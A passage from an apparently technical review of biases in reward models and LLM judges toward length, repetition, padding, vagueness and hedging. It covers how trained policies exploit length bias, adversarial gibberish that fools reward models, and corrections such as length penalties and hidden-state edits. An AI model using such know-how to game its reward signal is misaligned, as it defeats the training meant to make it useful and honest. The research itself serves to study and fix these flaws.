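The correction reduced biases linked to length and expressions of uncertainty, and it often reduced bias linked to an answer's position among several options. Before the correction, results varied by 2% to 28% with the position of the correct option. After the three corrections together, average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of human preferences, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

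The reward models' tendency to agree with the user was hard to correct. Fein and colleagues selected questions for which a reward model already gave the correct answer its highest score, then added a wrong suggestion to the user's message. The five models then favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Deleting the direction for agreement also reduced agreement with users who were right. The reward models also remained sensitive to the writing styles of particular language models. The correlations between style and score averaged about 0.1 in size and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models.

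Fein and colleagues present this division as a practical one, based on whether a bias responds to a simple correction. They do not infer that the biases that respond are strictly linear. They did not test repetition, which could fall on either side. Like agreement, repetition is a relation between two pieces of text. Deleting a direction could change how a model scores *w′* only if the last hidden state encodes that *w′* is a repeat. If *w′* is represented the same way as a new warning, the only direction available to delete is the one for warnings in general, which would also remove the reward for *w*.

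### Attention to the earlier conversation

If a user read the liver warning three messages ago, a reward model must use the conversation as well as the response to discount a repeat. In *Lost in the Context*, Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that a reward model they trained on hh-rlhf, based on Llama 3.1 8B, made little use of the conversation. They examined its attention weights, which control how strongly each position in the text draws on earlier positions. Most of the weight went to the special markers that separate the conversation from the response, some went to the response, and little went to the conversation.

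They then deleted more and more of the conversation, starting from the beginning. Accuracy was 72.0% with the full text, 71.9% with half of it removed, and still 68.5% with 90% removed. It dropped to 61.8% only when they removed 97%.

The data partly explain this result. The deletions left the end of the conversation intact. The user's latest question is usually there, and Dou and colleagues found that most of the relevant information in hh-rlhf is there too. A reward model trained on such conversations gains little by using earlier text. More specific evidence comes from case studies in which the researchers edited important parts of a conversation so that a previously good response no longer suited it. The response still received a relatively high score.

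Their remedy, AttnRM, adds a term to the training objective that increases attention to the relevant parts of the conversation and spreads it more evenly. On summaries of Reddit posts, a policy trained with this reward model won 62% of comparisons against a policy trained with a standard one and lost 29%. On requests for help, it won 38% and lost 22%, with the rest tied. Greater attention to the conversation seems to improve scoring in general, but the experiments did not test whether it lowers the score of a warning that the user has already read.

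*PEER* (2025) reports that an emotional support model's replies became more repetitive in the later stages of reinforcement learning. The developers responded by reducing the reward for replies that resembled the conversation history or one another. The reward model may not have favoured the repeats, however. The paper links them to entropy collapse, in which reinforcement learning narrows the range of a policy's outputs, and this can happen even if a repeat earns no more reward than a fresh reply.

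### Repeated text in two older reward models

Fandina, Choshen and colleagues at IBM (2024) tested repetition more directly in *How Safe is Your Safety Metric?*, which studied two OpenAssistant reward models as measures of harm. One was the DeBERTa model that Fein and colleagues later included in their comparison, and the other was based on a Pythia language model with 1.4 billion parameters. The researchers collected replies of up to 100 tokens from the language model Mistral 7B to 1,000 questions designed to elicit harmful answers. They scored each question with its reply, then repeated the question, the reply or both, and scored the result again. On average, scores fell as the number of copies rose.

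A plain sum could also produce this apparent penalty for repetition. If a harmful reply is worth −2 points and the model counts every copy in full, two copies are worth −4 and three are worth −6.

The size of the changes helps distinguish these explanations. Fandina and colleagues report the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average amount by which scores must move to turn one distribution into another. If each extra copy subtracted the same number of points, this distance would grow in proportion to the number of extra copies. The table compares the measured distances with that prediction, calculated from the distance for the first extra copy.

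| Copies of the reply | DeBERTa, measured | DeBERTa, if a sum | Pythia, measured | Pythia, if a sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.70 | – | – |
| 4 | 1.83 | 2.55 | 2.95 | 5.94 |
| 5 | 2.07 | 3.40 | – | – |
| 8 | – | – | 3.10 | 13.87 |
| 16 | – | – | 3.23 | 29.72 |

The measured changes in score level off quickly. The longest inputs may have exceeded the two models' limits of 512 and 1,024 tokens, but four copies of a 100-token reply should fit within both, so the later copies changed the score less than the first one did. The network could still be adding up the copies' contributions if it compressed very low totals towards a minimum score.

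Repeating only the question lowered scores too. The distance reached 0.90 for five copies with the DeBERTa model and 1.89 for sixteen copies with the Pythia model. The reply stayed the same, so adding up its contents can't explain the drop. Both models may give lower scores to any input unlike their training data.

A further test used replies with high scores. Fandina and colleagues took the top-scoring 10% of the question-and-reply pairs, joined random pairs two at a time to make 1,000 combinations, and compared the score of each combination with the average of its two original scores. A large share of the combinations scored considerably lower. Let *b* be the score with no reply and let *v*<sub>1</sub> and *v*<sub>2</sub> be the values of the two replies. For a sum, the difference is

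$$\underbrace{(b + v_1 + v_2)}_{\text{combination}} - \underbrace{\Big(b + \frac{v_1+v_2}{2}\Big)}_{\text{average}} = \frac{v_1+v_2}{2}$$

The combination falls below the average only if the two values add up to less than zero, so these replies would have to be worse than no reply at all. The researchers did not report scores for empty replies, so this is possible, but it is unlikely for the replies at the top of the scale. Averaging the two values fails as well, because it predicts no difference between the combination and the average.

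The evidence goes against a growing sum of negative values. It does not establish a specific penalty for repetition, because the combinations joined different questions and replies, and two questions followed by two answers is an unusual format. Selecting the highest scores also favours replies whose scores depend partly on a quirk of wording, which any change to the text might disturb.

Fein and colleagues found that the DeBERTa model favours longer solutions to mathematics problems, so length alone is a poor explanation for its scores. The model may score copied text differently from elaboration, although the two studies used very different prompts.

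Fandina and colleagues also had two LLM judges, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, rate the harm in each exchange from 1 to 5. Repetition barely changed these ratings. Coverage would predict this, because a harmful instruction is no more harmful the second time. But their tests of order suggest that the opening may largely determine the rating, in which case later copies would have little effect whatever they contain. When the researchers joined 16 exchanges, GPT-4o rated 80% of the combinations as safe with the least harmful exchanges first, about 40% in random order, and 1% with the most harmful first.

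### A feature for exact repeats

*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* found a feature in a reward model that lowered the score of answers that repeated earlier text. A related feature became active on punctuation after the repeated words. Removing both features from the model's computation raised the scores of these answers, as expected if they penalised repetition.

Averaged over five questions and four phrasings of each answer, the effect was largest for exact repeats, small for paraphrases, and absent for unrelated answers. The two features therefore seem to respond mainly to matching words and only weakly to matching meaning. In the paracetamol example, a verbatim copy of the liver warning would lose points, but the reworded warning *w′* would lose few. The coverage formula counts both as repeats, so a reward model with only these features would approximate it poorly.

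Removing the features closed only part of the gap between repeated and fresh answers, so other parts of the network must also respond to the difference. The study searched for features only in the 2,000 pairs, out of about 155,000, with the largest score differences, and its test texts were all shorter than 100 tokens. Its reward model, based on the older language model GPT-J and trained on hh-rlhf, was weak, and stronger models may recognise paraphrases better.

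### LLM judges and redundant answers

The best-known test of reworded repetition, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), concerns LLM judges. It used 23 model answers that contained a numbered list. GPT-4 rephrased each list without adding information, and the researchers placed the new version before the original, so a list of five points became ten items, five of them repeats. A judge failed if it rated the longer answer as better.

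Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), while GPT-4 failed on 2 (8.7%). All three judges declared a tie when the answers were identical, so they weren't choosing a winner at random. For Claude v1 and GPT-3.5, the reworded list usually had a positive marginal contribution.

The test shows the direction of that contribution but not its size. A judge that gave the second list one tenth of the value of the first would fail as often as one that gave it full value. To measure a discount, Zheng and colleagues would have needed a third version with five new points in place of the five reworded ones.

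Later experiments used wordier answers instead of exact duplicates. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had a language model lengthen the worse answer in pairs with a verifiably right answer. They tested Qwen3 4B, a small open model, as the judge. Its consistency score was 73.9% when it gave a verdict immediately and 83.5% when it wrote out its reasoning first. On difficult chat questions, reasoning raised the score from 59.5% to 71.9%. Even with reasoning, wordier wrong answers still misled the judge fairly often. Because the lengthened answers were also wrong, the scores reflect both the effect of verbosity and the judge's ability to spot errors.

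*Judging the Judges* separated length from information more carefully. Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length, with instructions to elaborate but add no new facts. Five language models then compared each expansion with the original. Bias was measured as the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so 0 means no overall preference. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4.

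Across 50 pairs, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the short answer six more times than the long one, which is too small a difference to establish a firm preference. The difference between Claude and Llama is much larger. These corrected figures replace an earlier analysis that confused the longer answer with the one shown first, but one passage in the paper still contains the earlier claim that every judge preferred shorter answers.

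The study also included 25 pairs in which one answer was complete and the other stopped after about 40% of the text. Each of the five judges chose the complete answer in 88% to 100% of cases, so they could detect missing content and were not simply choosing the shorter text. The two Gemini models and Llama also preferred answers with extra words but no extra facts. None of the paper's methods for reducing bias, which included step-by-step reasoning and a written rubric, lowered this preference in every judge.

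Expanding a text without adding facts is not the same as repeating it, and the judges may have rewarded a more thorough tone. Even so, the results show that no single rule fits all judges, so a developer who uses an LLM judge as a reward has to test that particular model.

### Tests on stronger reward models

The test of stronger reward models that comes closest to testing repetition is in *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark alters prompts and responses in ways that should not change which response is better, and the researchers applied it to ten of the highest-ranked open reward models of late 2024. In the test closest to repetition, they added five empty phrases, each either "and true is true" or "and false is not true", to the end of the prompt and of both responses.

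The test records whether the better response keeps the higher score. This helps find fragile models, but it can't show how much a repeat changes the score, because the order stays the same whether the filler adds 5 points to both responses or subtracts 5 points from both.

Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give similar scores to a text and its paraphrase. In the ordinary chat part of the benchmark, the alterations reduced this model's accuracy by 7.9 percentage points, compared with 15.3 for a model with standard training. This training should bring the values of *w* and *w′* closer together when each appears alone. It would not by itself make the second warning worthless, because the plain sum and coverage differ only when both warnings appear.

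One recent reward model, based on Qwen3 32B, seems to favor short answers in a small example. Nikulkov used the model to score answers to a question about the capital of Italy, and "Rome" scored highest. In "It is Rome", the opening words lowered the running score until the name appeared. Adding that Rome is also known as the Eternal City lowered the score too, and it recovered only partly once the fact was complete. A fixed positive value for every true statement would not produce this drop. However, the example covers only one question, and the extra fact was unrequested, not repeated.

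*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) found that scores from a Llama-based reward model also don't grow steadily on long, repetitive text written to fool a reward model. Such text is too unlike an ordinary answer to show how the model would score a second liver warning.

No controlled test of repeated statements on a current reward model appears to have been published. Such a test would start from ordinary, harmless answers and add one sentence at a time: a copy of an earlier statement, a paraphrase of it, a new and useful statement, or an irrelevant one. The four additions would need similar lengths so that a preference for long or short answers affected them equally. Placing the original statement in an earlier message would show whether any discount for repetition extends beyond a single response.

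## Padding and length

Length is much easier to measure than repetition, so most of the evidence about padding concerns length. A reward model has length bias if the length of a response affects its score even when quality stays the same. The bias can favour long responses or short ones.

### How length comes to stand in for content

Longer answers often contain more information. A paracetamol answer with the dose and the liver warning is both longer and more useful than one with only the dose. Labelers who choose the fuller answer therefore also choose the longer one. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) found that chosen responses were generally longer than rejected ones across 14 common preference datasets. A network trained on such data can reduce its loss by learning which content is valuable or, much more easily, by learning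 that longer responses tend to be chosen.

Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way To Go*, measured how often the longer response in a pair was preferred in three datasets. It was preferred in 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT, which has human judgments of long answers to general questions. The figure was 59.6% in the Stack Exchange data, which has technical answers ranked by upvotes, and 63.1% in RLCD, which has conversations with machine-generated preferences.

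Length is a weak signal of preference in the WebGPT data, where always choosing the longer response picks the preferred one 55.7% of the time. For a reward model given only which response was longer, the best score gap under the Bradley-Terry loss would be log(0.557/0.443), or about 0.23 points. Yet when Singhal and colleagues scored sets of eight responses to the same prompt, score and length had an average correlation of 0.72. Even a small effect of length produces a high correlation if little else moves the score. The WebGPT reward model picked the preferred response only 61.5% of the time, not far above the 55.7% from length alone.

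The model's behavior during training supports the same conclusion. For most pairs, the gap between the two scores stayed near zero. Nearly all of the model's confident, correct predictions were on pairs where the longer response had won, and most of its confident mistakes were on pairs where the shorter one had won.

### What policies learned from length

Singhal and colleagues then trained LLaMA 7B, a small open model, against these reward models. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack Exchange and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. To separate length from other improvements, they grouped answers into 20-token length bins and measured how much the reward rose within each bin. On WebGPT the average reward rose by 0.82, but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length. Overall, they attributed to length about 70% to 90% of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD, and about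 40% on Stack Exchange.

They also trained policies with a reward that ignored everything except length:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{N} - 1\right|$$

This peaks when the answer has *N* tokens, with *N* set between 120 and 200. Language models acting as annotators preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's in 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons. Policies trained with the learned reward models won 58%, 58% and 63% of comparisons.

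The annotators may have favoured length, but that can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer text than training on length did (141 tokens against 118) but won only 48% of comparisons. Longer answers from a small model in 2023 may also have been more informative.

Those training runs were short, with at most 400 steps. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (Kim and Seo, 2024) trained for up to 5,000 steps and measured quality with Starling, a reward model with 34 billion parameters. Its first reward was the number of words in the answer divided by 100. Starling's scores rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps, then fell while the answers kept getting longer.

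The final length-trained policy averaged 351 tokens per answer, with a repetition rate of 0.32 for four-word sequences. A policy trained on Starling's scores averaged 220 tokens, with a rate of 0.08. Starling evidently did not score the longer text as a growing sum of positive values. But the drop in score can't be attributed to repetition alone, because the length-trained policy also wrote more irrelevant sentences.

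Kim and Seo next multiplied the length reward by the share of three-word sequences that were distinct. An answer of *n* words contains *n* − 2 such sequences. If *u* of them are distinct, the reward is

$$\frac{n}{100} \times \frac{u}{n-2} \approx \frac{u}{100}$$

This reward is close to a coverage function whose points are three-word sequences. A verbatim copy of the liver warning adds almost nothing because its sequences have already appeared, while the reworded warning *w′* earns nearly full credit because most of its sequences are new. With this reward, Starling's scores still fell eventually, but by much less.

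Two more features closed most of the gap. One measured how relevant the answer was to the prompt, and the other replaced the length reward with similarity to a reference answer when the question called for a fixed, factual reply. With both, the rank correlation between the hand-built reward and Starling's scores over training reached 0.99 on Anthropic's dialogue data, compared with −0.66 for length alone.

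Multiplying the features worked better than adding them. With multiplication, extra words add little to the reward for an irrelevant answer, instead of adding as much as they would for a relevant one.

A few simple features can thus reproduce much of a reward model's effect on a policy, but not its individual judgments. On RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs, the full hand-built reward scored the better response higher 59.5% of the time, compared with 85.1% for Starling.

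### Desirability and information mass

Hu and colleagues tried to explain why LLM judges prefer longer responses by splitting quality into two parts. **Desirability**, *D*, is the probability that the judge accepts a response. It depends on properties such as correctness, consistency and toxicity, and not on length. **Information mass**, *H*, is the amount of information in the response, which they measure by its conditional entropy given the prompt. They assume that quality is proportional to the sum:

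$$Q(y \mid x) \propto D(y \mid x) + H(y \mid x)$$

They tested the two parts separately, with GPT-4 as the judge and its ordinary answers as the baseline. Asking for biased, illogical or toxic answers with similar entropy reduced the win rate. Asking for concise answers reduced it from 50% to 16%, and asking for detailed ones raised it to 66%. These results show that both parts affect the win rate, but not that the parts add, since a product of *D* and *H* would predict the same changes.

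A sum of desirability and information mass also differs from a sum over statements. When Hu and colleagues pasted an answer three times in a row, its information mass stayed the same but it won less than 50% of comparisons with the single copy, so the extra copies had negative value for this judge. They attribute the loss to lower consistency, which counts towards desirability.

Longer answers also bring diminishing returns in information mass. Answers averaging 913 words were more than six times as long as those averaging 146 words, but their average entropy was only about a quarter higher. The win rate rose from 21% to 71% at about 708 words, then fell to 67% for the longest answers.

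The experiment with copies did not include paraphrases, so it leaves open whether *H* would discount the reworded warning *w′*. Hu and colleagues cite John von Neumann's definition of entropy, which applies to matrices. A common way to use it on text is to represent each piece of text as a vector of length 1, average the products **vv**<sup>⊤</sup> into a matrix, and compute

$$H = -\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i$$

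from the matrix's eigenvalues λ<sub>i</sub>. The result is high when the vectors point in many different directions.

In a simplified version of the paracetamol example, each sentence of the answer has one vector. If the vectors for the dose, *d*, and the warning, *w*, are at right angles, the entropy of the two-sentence answer is log 2, or 0.69. The table shows how the entropy changes when a third sentence is added whose vector is also at right angles to *d*. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the new vector and *w*.

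| Third sentence | Similarity to *w* | Entropy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of *w* | 1 | 0.64 | −0.06 |
| Close paraphrase | 0.9 | 0.77 | +0.08 |
| Loose paraphrase | 0.5 | 1.01 | +0.32 |
| Warning about a different risk | 0 | 1.10 | +0.41 |

Copying only the warning lowers the entropy because it makes the mixture less even, while copying the whole answer leaves the entropy unchanged. The measure discounts a paraphrase only to the extent that the language model represents the two wordings similarly. Since hidden states reflect wording as well as meaning, the discount could be small. The measure also ignores relevance, so a sentence about the history of aspirin would add as much as a new safety warning if its vector were equally distinct.

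### Padded and vague answers

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared human and model preferences on the same altered answers. For 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to make it longer without changing anything else, then rewrote the long version to make it shorter. The study compared these two rewrites with each other, not with the original, so that both would have any side effects of rewriting. Three people judged each pair, and the majority's choice counted as the human preference.

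People preferred the longer version in 33.7% of pairs. Four reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, scored it higher in 60.1% of pairs on average. The longer versions contained some new information as well as padding. In a sample pair about exercise, the longer answer adds a recommended duration of 30 minutes a day and mentions the stress hormone cortisol. The reward models may therefore have been rewarding extra details that people found unnecessary.

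The study applied the same method to lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. People and reward models both favored lists. Their choices differed on jargon at least as much as on length, with people choosing the more technical version in 20.9% of pairs and the reward models in 47.5%.

The vagueness test is the most relevant to whether reward models add up content. It used questions about research on language processing. GPT-4o rewrote each answer to touch on many aspects of the topic without explaining any of them, then produced a specific version of about the same length that went deeper into one aspect. The reward models scored the vague version higher about 61% of the time, and their preferences differed from the human majority's on more than half of the pairs. For this test, three of the researchers served as the human judges because the questions required expertise.

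In one example, a vague answer has headings for datasets, methods, evaluation, applications and several other topics, with little under each. If every heading earns 1 point, eight headings earn 8 points and beat a detailed explanation worth 5. No heading repeats another, so a coverage function gives the same result and removing duplicates would not correct the error. The reward would also have to give less value to points that the answer mentions but doesn't explain.

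Three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also differed from people most on length and vagueness. Averaged across all five features, a feature's presence correlated at −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices.

As a remedy, Bharadwaj and colleagues created new training pairs. They took existing pairs in which neither response had the unwanted feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and kept the original label. For length, they retrained each reward model on 1,000 such pairs. The preference for longer answers fell by 15.2 percentage points, but disagreement with people fell by only 3.4 points (95% confidence interval from a fall of 17.8 to a rise of 11.0). For vagueness, disagreement fell much more clearly, by 22.7 points (interval from 9.4 to 36.0). Average accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed.

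The design of the new pairs may help explain the weak result for length. The rejected response was already worse before GPT-4o lengthened it, so the model learns to prefer a better, shorter response over a worse, longer one. It doesn't learn to distinguish useful additions from useless ones. People preferred about a third of the longer answers, and a reward model that learned to penalize length in general would get those wrong.

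### Reward models that penalise length

Some newer reward models have the opposite bias. Fein and colleagues tested their five models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. A language model wrote correct solutions averaging 171 words, then expanded them to an average of 477. The researchers compared each version with an incorrect solution of about 184 words. A reward model without length bias should choose the correct solution equally often in both comparisons.

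The older DeBERTa model performed at chance with the short correct solutions and much better with the long ones, so it was mostly rewarding length. Several leading models were less accurate with the long solutions, sometimes scoring a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Fein and colleagues link this to training data that developers had curated to remove the older preference for long responses.

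These models do not simply add a fixed positive value for every statement, because the extra 306 words lowered the score. But the drop doesn't show that the models detect repetition. A model that gave every repeat full value could also lower the score if it subtracted a penalty for each word and the penalties outweighed the value of the repeats.

A reward model can penalize wordiness even if its scores correlate positively with length. On RewardBench 2, where longer responses can also contain more content, the scores of Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.27 with length. The reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, which preferred longer answers, used an earlier Skywork dataset and scored answers to chat questions instead of mathematics problems. Either difference could explain why the bias changed direction.

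### Length penalties

The simplest correction subtracts an amount proportional to length:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \alpha\,\lvert y\rvert$$

Here |*y*| is the number of characters in the response and α is the penalty per character. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) tested this penalty with α = 0.001, which subtracts 1 point for every 1,000 characters. The paper also tested a method that estimates the effect of length by regression and subtracts it. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench for FsfairX, an open reward model based on Llama 3, split by whether the better response was longer or shorter than the other. The last row shows the paper's own method, which the next subsection explains.

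| Scoring method | Better response is longer | Better response is shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 95.14% | 77.93% |
| Length penalty | 93.45% | 85.12% |
| Regression on length | 93.45% | 85.95% |
| Neuron intervention | 95.25% | 78.02% |

The penalty helps when the shorter response is better and hurts when the longer one is. The gains outweigh the losses on this benchmark, but could fall short of them with a different mix of questions. The trade-off is steeper on a second benchmark, RM-Bench. There, the regression method raised FsfairX's accuracy from 50% to 80% on pairs where the worse response had the more elaborate style, but lowered it from 88% to 60% on pairs where the better response did.

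The paracetamol answer shows why no such correction can distinguish a repeat from new information. Suppose *w′*, the reworded liver warning, and *x*, a warning about a different risk, each have 80 characters, and the reward model adds 3 points for either one. A penalty of 0.001 per character reduces both gains to 2.92, so the repeat still raises the score as much as the new warning. A penalty large enough to make adding *w′* lower the score would make adding *x* lower it too, which is also why a larger penalty per sentence could not repair the sum.

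More generally, let *c* be any correction that depends only on length, and let both three-sentence answers have length *L*. Then

$$\big[r(d\,w\,x) - c(L)\big] - \big[r(d\,w\,w') - c(L)\big] = r(d\,w\,x) - r(d\,w\,w')$$

A length penalty subtracts the same amount from two answers of equal length, so if the original reward model can't tell them apart, the corrected one can't either. The penalty works better on a reward model that already discounts repeats, because it then only has to account for the time spent reading.

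Penalties can also disrupt training. When Singhal and colleagues added one during reinforcement learning, the reward did not rise on two of their three datasets.

Hu and colleagues instead control for length in evaluation with AdapAlpaca, a benchmark that compares each answer with a reference answer whose length falls in the same 200-word range. For three styles of GPT-4 answer, the judge's win rates came within about 1 percentage point of those from human evaluators. This method prevents an answer from winning just because it is longer, but the judge still determines whether 100 words of new facts beat 100 words of repetition.

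### Changing the training data

Singhal and colleagues tried to remove the length signal from the data by discarding pairs until, for each difference in length, the longer response won as often as the shorter one. On WebGPT, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On Stack Exchange, the correlation nearly vanished and accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%. The policy trained with this reward model wrote 148 tokens per answer instead of 257 and won 57% of comparisons with the standard policy. Balancing the data therefore works only where the reward model can learn something other than length.

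In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) created response pairs that vary length and content separately. Some variants change a response's length but keep its meaning, by adding or deleting filler, repeating sentences or removing redundant ones, and paraphrasing. Others keep the length but change the content, for example by replacing a fact or removing a detail.

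The researchers use the first kind of variant, which changes only a response's length, to test for length bias. If a reward model prefers response *A* to response *B* but reverses its choice in more than half of the comparisons after one response's length changes, they treat the original preference as length bias. They then train on the reversed comparisons, with *B* as the winner. They also train the model to prefer *A* to a version of equal length with worse content. According to the paper, this training reduces length bias and leads policies to write more concisely.

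This method addresses repetition more directly than a length penalty does, because its variants include reused and paraphrased sentences. But neither kind of training pair compares an answer with the same answer plus a repeat. If such pairs were added, with *d w* preferred to *d w w′*, the training data would also need pairs in which *d w x* is preferred to *d w*. Otherwise, the model might learn to reject every third sentence.

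### Editing a trained reward model

Other methods correct a reward model without retraining the whole network. Shinoda and colleagues look for neurons whose activity rises or falls with a response's length or with one of four other features, such as exclamation marks and bold text. When the model scores a response, they set each of these neurons to its median activity. This changes fewer than 2% of all neurons.

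As the table above shows, the intervention avoids the trade-off of a length penalty but barely changes FsfairX's accuracy on either group of pairs. Its effect on policies did not come mainly from changing answer length. When a 2-billion-parameter reward model selected training data for Llama 3 8B, the intervention raised the policy's win rate from 47.5% to 50.1%, while the average answer stayed at about 2,200 characters. The length penalty cut the average answer to 1,571 characters and the win rate to 40.2%.

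Fein and colleagues use the method from the previous section to delete a direction for length from the last hidden state. On RewardBench 2, this reduced the correlation between length and score in the DeBERTa model from 0.61 to 0.07. In Skywork's Llama model, which penalised wordy solutions, it raised the correlation slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31, so the same procedure can correct biases in either direction. When the five reward models chose among 64 solutions to each GSM8K problem, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

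These methods require developers to decide in advance which bias to correct. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, instead choose corrections for each new dataset. They first train a sparse autoencoder with one designated feature for each of several attributes, including length, verbosity, formatting, confidence and hedging. For an attribute *a*, they calculate the direction **c**<sub>a</sub> in which the hidden state tends to move as the attribute increases. They then change the weights **w** of the reward model's linear head:

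$$\mathbf{w}' = \mathbf{w} - \lambda_a\,\frac{\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{c}_a}{\mathbf{c}_a^{\top}\mathbf{c}_a}\,\mathbf{c}_a$$

The number λ<sub>a</sub> sets the strength of the correction. At 1, that direction has no effect on the head's output. Liu and colleagues choose the strength that changes scores most without reducing accuracy on known preferences by more than a set amount. On a new dataset, they rank the attributes by how strongly the scores depend on each one and how much each correction would change the scores. This step needs responses but no preference labels, and 100 examples usually led to the same choice as the full dataset.

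Combining several corrections raised the accuracy of five reward models by an average of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points on three benchmarks of bias. The corrections also reduced how much answers lengthened during training. Qwen3 4B averaged 274 words per answer before training. Training against an uncorrected reward model increased this to 331, while training against the corrected one increased it to 285. Claude Sonnet 5, acting as judge, gave the shorter answers a higher quality score, 4.53 out of 10 compared with 4.29.

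Unlike a length penalty, an edit to the head can change the scores of two equally long answers by different amounts, but only if their hidden states differ along the edited direction. A separate correction for verbosity might therefore lower the score of *d w w′* more than that of *d w x*, but the benchmark gains reflect corrections for many biases and do not isolate the effect of repetition.

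## Hedges, caveats and warnings already given

A length penalty treats a disclaimer like any other text of the same length. But disclaimers serve readers in different ways, and some lose value faster than others when an answer repeats them.

### Uncertainty, qualifications and warnings

A statement of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, but", indicates how likely a claim is to be right. It helps the reader decide whether to rely on the answer or check it. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, built this decision into a trivia game. Players saw answers from an imaginary AI agent. Relying on an answer earned 1 point if it was right and lost 1 point if it was wrong, while choosing to look it up scored 0. If an answer is right with probability *p*, relying on it is worth

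$$p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$$

Half of the agent's answers were wrong, so a player who relied on all of them would average 0 points per question. If the agent hedges every wrong answer and no right ones, a player who relies only on the unhedged answers averages 0.5. A second hedge on the same answer adds nothing, because the player has already decided to look it up. If the agent hedges every answer, the hedges no longer help the player tell wrong answers from right ones.

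A qualification changes the advice itself. The paracetamol answer might add that adults who weigh less than 50 kg may need a lower dose. Repeating this in the next sentence is useless. But if the user later asks for a dosing schedule, one that omits the qualification could be wrong for someone under 50 kg. Because the qualification complements the dose, it may need to appear again wherever the dose does.

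A safety warning, such as *w*, is meant to affect what the user does, so the value of repeating it depends on whether the user noticed and remembers it. One fixed reward for all caveats would therefore be too high or too low for most of them.

### Reward models mark down uncertainty

Zhou and colleagues used OpenAssistant's DeBERTa reward model, one of the five that Fein and colleagues later tested, to score answers to questions about capital cities, phrased in 30 common ways. Plain statements such as "It's…" scored 4.03 on average, confident ones such as "I'm certain it's…" scored 0.82, and hedged ones scored −1.86. At these average scores, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a plain statement a 99.7% chance of beating a hedged one. The model penalised hedges much more than expressions of certainty, but it penalised both, so it did not favour confidence as such.

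Human raters also disliked hedges, but only mildly. In the preference datasets behind this reward model, hedges appeared in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones. In direct comparisons, raters preferred hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. A preference of that size corresponds to a gap of less than half a point, but the measured gap was 5.89. The test answers were very short, so the hedge made up much of the text, which may have exaggerated the effect.

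Removing hedges affects how people use the answers. In the trivia game, players relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on expressions of certainty, but looked up about 90% of the hedged answers. When the agent was confidently wrong in five of the first 20 rounds, players made the right decision in 76% of those five rounds and in only 86% of the later rounds, when its wording was accurate. When the agent instead hedged right answers needlessly, players made the right decision only 66% of the time at first, but 98% of the time later. These figures are rough because each group had only about 25 people, but they suggest that false confidence does longer-lasting harm than needless hedging.

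Newer reward models also penalise uncertainty. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to answers in four sets of questions on mathematics, common sense and general knowledge. Let *C* be a correct answer, *I* an incorrect one, and *U* the expression of uncertainty. For a reward model capable of answering the question, they propose the ranking

$$r(C) \ge r(C+U) \ge r(I+U) \ge r(I)$$

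Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer contained the hedge. All five reward models also scored a direct wrong answer higher than a hedged wrong one, which reverses the last part of the ranking.

A reward that gives every hedge the same non-zero value cannot produce this ranking. Suppose a hedge adds *u* points to any answer. Under the ranking, a hedge cannot raise the score of a correct answer or lower the score of an incorrect one, so *u* must be 0. A reward for appropriate hedging must therefore depend on whether the hedged claim is correct. A fixed penalty can also change which answer scores higher. If a correct answer leads a wrong one by 1.5 points and the penalty for a hedge is 2 points, adding a hedge to the correct answer puts it half a point behind.

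After the correction described earlier, which deletes one direction from the last hidden state, each model scored direct answers above hedged ones on questions where it had ranked the direct answers correctly, and did the reverse where it had ranked them incorrectly. The models' scores seem to have already contained some of the required interaction, masked by a general penalty for hedging. None of these experiments repeated a hedge, so they don't show whether a second "I'm not sure" lowers the score as much as the first.

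### How over-hedging can still arise

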